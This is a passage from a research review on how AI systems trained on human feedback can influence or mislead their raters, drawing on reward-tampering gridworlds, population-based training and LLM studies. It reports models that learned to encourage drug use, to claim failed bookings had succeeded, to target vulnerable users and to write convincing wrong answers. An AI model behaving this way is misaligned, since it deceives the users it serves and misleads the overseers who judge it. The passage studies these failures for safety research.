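The agents in this theory know how feedback will change their reward and plan accordingly. Most preference-based algorithms instead improve the policy under the latest reward estimate. Everitt and colleagues show why this matters with a grid containing rocks, diamonds and a user. The agent starts with a reward function that wrongly favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects it, and stepping on special tiles lets the agent change the function itself. The optimal behaviour depends on what the agent optimises:

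- An agent that maximises whatever reward it will receive makes both rocks and diamonds valuable and collects both.
- An agent that judges the future by its current reward function, but foresees that a correction would change its later actions, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that judges the future by its current reward function, and plans as if it would keep that function, doesn't avoid the user. It gets corrected and collects diamonds, as intended.

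PEBBLE seems closest to the last of these. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and a person's answer after step 10 decides whether each remaining step earns 1 for an easy task or 0.1 for a hard one. If an early action raises the chance that the person picks the easy task from 50% to 70%, it adds 0.2 × (90 − 9) = 16.2 to the expected return. An algorithm that adds up rewards as the agent receives them would reinforce this action, even if the agent had no model of why it worked.

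PEBBLE relabels every step with the same reward function, and its critic values the next state by what the current policy would do there. The early action therefore gets no credit for changing the reward, unless the person's answer also changes the state. This is deduced from the algorithm's design, not from experiments. Everitt and colleagues report related analyses suggesting that off-policy methods such as Q-learning may naturally ignore future reward changes, while some variants of SARSA, an on-policy method, may account for them.

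Feedback during an episode is also unusual in robot training, where people usually judge clips from episodes that have already ended. The risk is greater for an assistant that talks to the same person for weeks and learns from their reactions.

### Selection among policies

Even an algorithm that optimizes only its immediate reward can influence people if another process selects among its results. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a simple game. Cooperating lowers an agent's reward by ½ in the current round but raises it by 1 in the next. The agents had a discount factor of 0, so they were supposed to ignore the next round and defect.

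Ordinary training nearly always produced defectors. The experimenters then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. The selection step favoured agents that had benefited from their own earlier cooperation, even though no individual agent was optimising for later rounds.

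Even without any selection, Q-learning failed in three of five runs, where it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent usually repeats its last action, so it mostly sees a reward of 0 for cooperating after cooperating and −½ for defecting after defecting. A discount factor of 0 therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will behave as if the future didn't matter.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices change what users like and which users stay. Population-based training made the recommendations more accurate, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. Rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that none benefits from its own influence, largely solved the problem in the simple game but not in the recommender. The experimenters built the possibility of influence into the simulation, so the results show that selection can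 increase such influence, but not how strongly real recommenders change people.

In some preference-based systems, people also select among policies. In ICPL, a person picks the best of six policies, and in the drone experiment the annotator chose which version to keep. If one version had made the annotator more lenient, the selection could have favoured it. Nothing in either experiment suggests that this happened, and a drone seen only in short clips has few ways to influence an annotator.

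### Chatbots that learn from their users

An agent doesn't need to plan over future rewards to influence its raters if the influencing behaviour itself gets a better rating. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on approval from simulated users. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest model and trained it on the replies that got especially good or bad ratings. This resembles online preference learning, except that users rated single conversations instead of comparing pairs.

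Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted encouragement. It also learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because users couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when told about it. When only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to give such advice to them and behave properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change.

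One of the settings comes close to the problem in the theory, because the model influenced users' later feedback by influencing what they did. Users asked whether they should try something harmful, acted on the advice, and then rated the rest of the conversation. Those who went ahead had a good experience in the simulation and gave higher ratings, so the model learned to play down the risks. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, and the conversations lasted only two turns. When they allowed up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly.

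Their remedies had mixed results. Adding safety data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the false booking claims, but the trained model then learned to talk users out of booking. Language models played all the users, so these experiments show what behavior training can produce when feedback is exploitable, but not how often real users' feedback is exploitable.

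### Evidence with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs, and had people judge the outputs. After training, the share of outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but accuracy barely improved. When the question-answering model was trained with a reward model made for that task, the share of its wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. The question-answering model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and the programming model had learned to write incorrect programs that passed evaluators' simple tests.

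In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what this shows. They found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward models never saw the passages. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and could only learn to sound convincing. When they supplied the full passages and used a newer model, training with the general-purpose reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they restored both flaws but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, and the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

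The human evaluators did have the passages, and the trained model did mislead them more often. The critique doesn't change those findings, but it makes the experiment weak evidence about what normal training does. The critique has gaps, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study and retrained a model in only one of the three set-ups. They accept that optimising for feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback.

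Williams and colleagues explain that user feedback is riskier than feedback from paid annotators because a conversation gives the model clues about what will work on that user, while a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. It also cites earlier findings that human raters tend to prefer answers that match a user's beliefs.

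*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured misleading language directly. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating, 48% more than before. In a test called Marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). Approval and misleading language rose together, but these counts don't measure how many evaluators formed false beliefs.

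There is less evidence for more direct tampering. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the computer storing an agent's rewards can be part of the environment in which the agent acts, so the agent could in principle alter those rewards. It cites evidence only of weak forms of tampering, in scenarios that experimenters engineered.

### When the person's own preferences change

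An agent could mislead an evaluator about its behaviour without changing what the evaluator wants, but it could also change those preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this by replacing the single reward function with a family $R_\theta$, where θ describes the person's current preferences and can change under the agent's influence. The same step can then be good under $R_\theta$ and bad under $R_{\theta'}$.

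Suppose a film recommender can show a user the documentaries they like now, which they value at 5, or get them hooked on thrillers, which they will then value at 8. The change is an improvement by the user's new preferences but may be a loss by the old ones. The Bradley-Terry model can't determine which preferences should count, because it assumes that all the comparisons come from one fixed reward function. A learner that always fits the latest answers in effect uses the new preferences as the standard, and the paper argues that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence of this kind.

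None of the experiments above measured a lasting change in what real people want. To test for one, two groups of raters could judge the same fixed set of clips before and after several weeks of labelling. The first group would label clips from an agent that learns from their labels, and the control group would label clips from an agent that doesn't. If only the first group's judgements moved towards what its agent could do easily, that would be evidence that the agent had influenced people's preferences, not just their individual answers.
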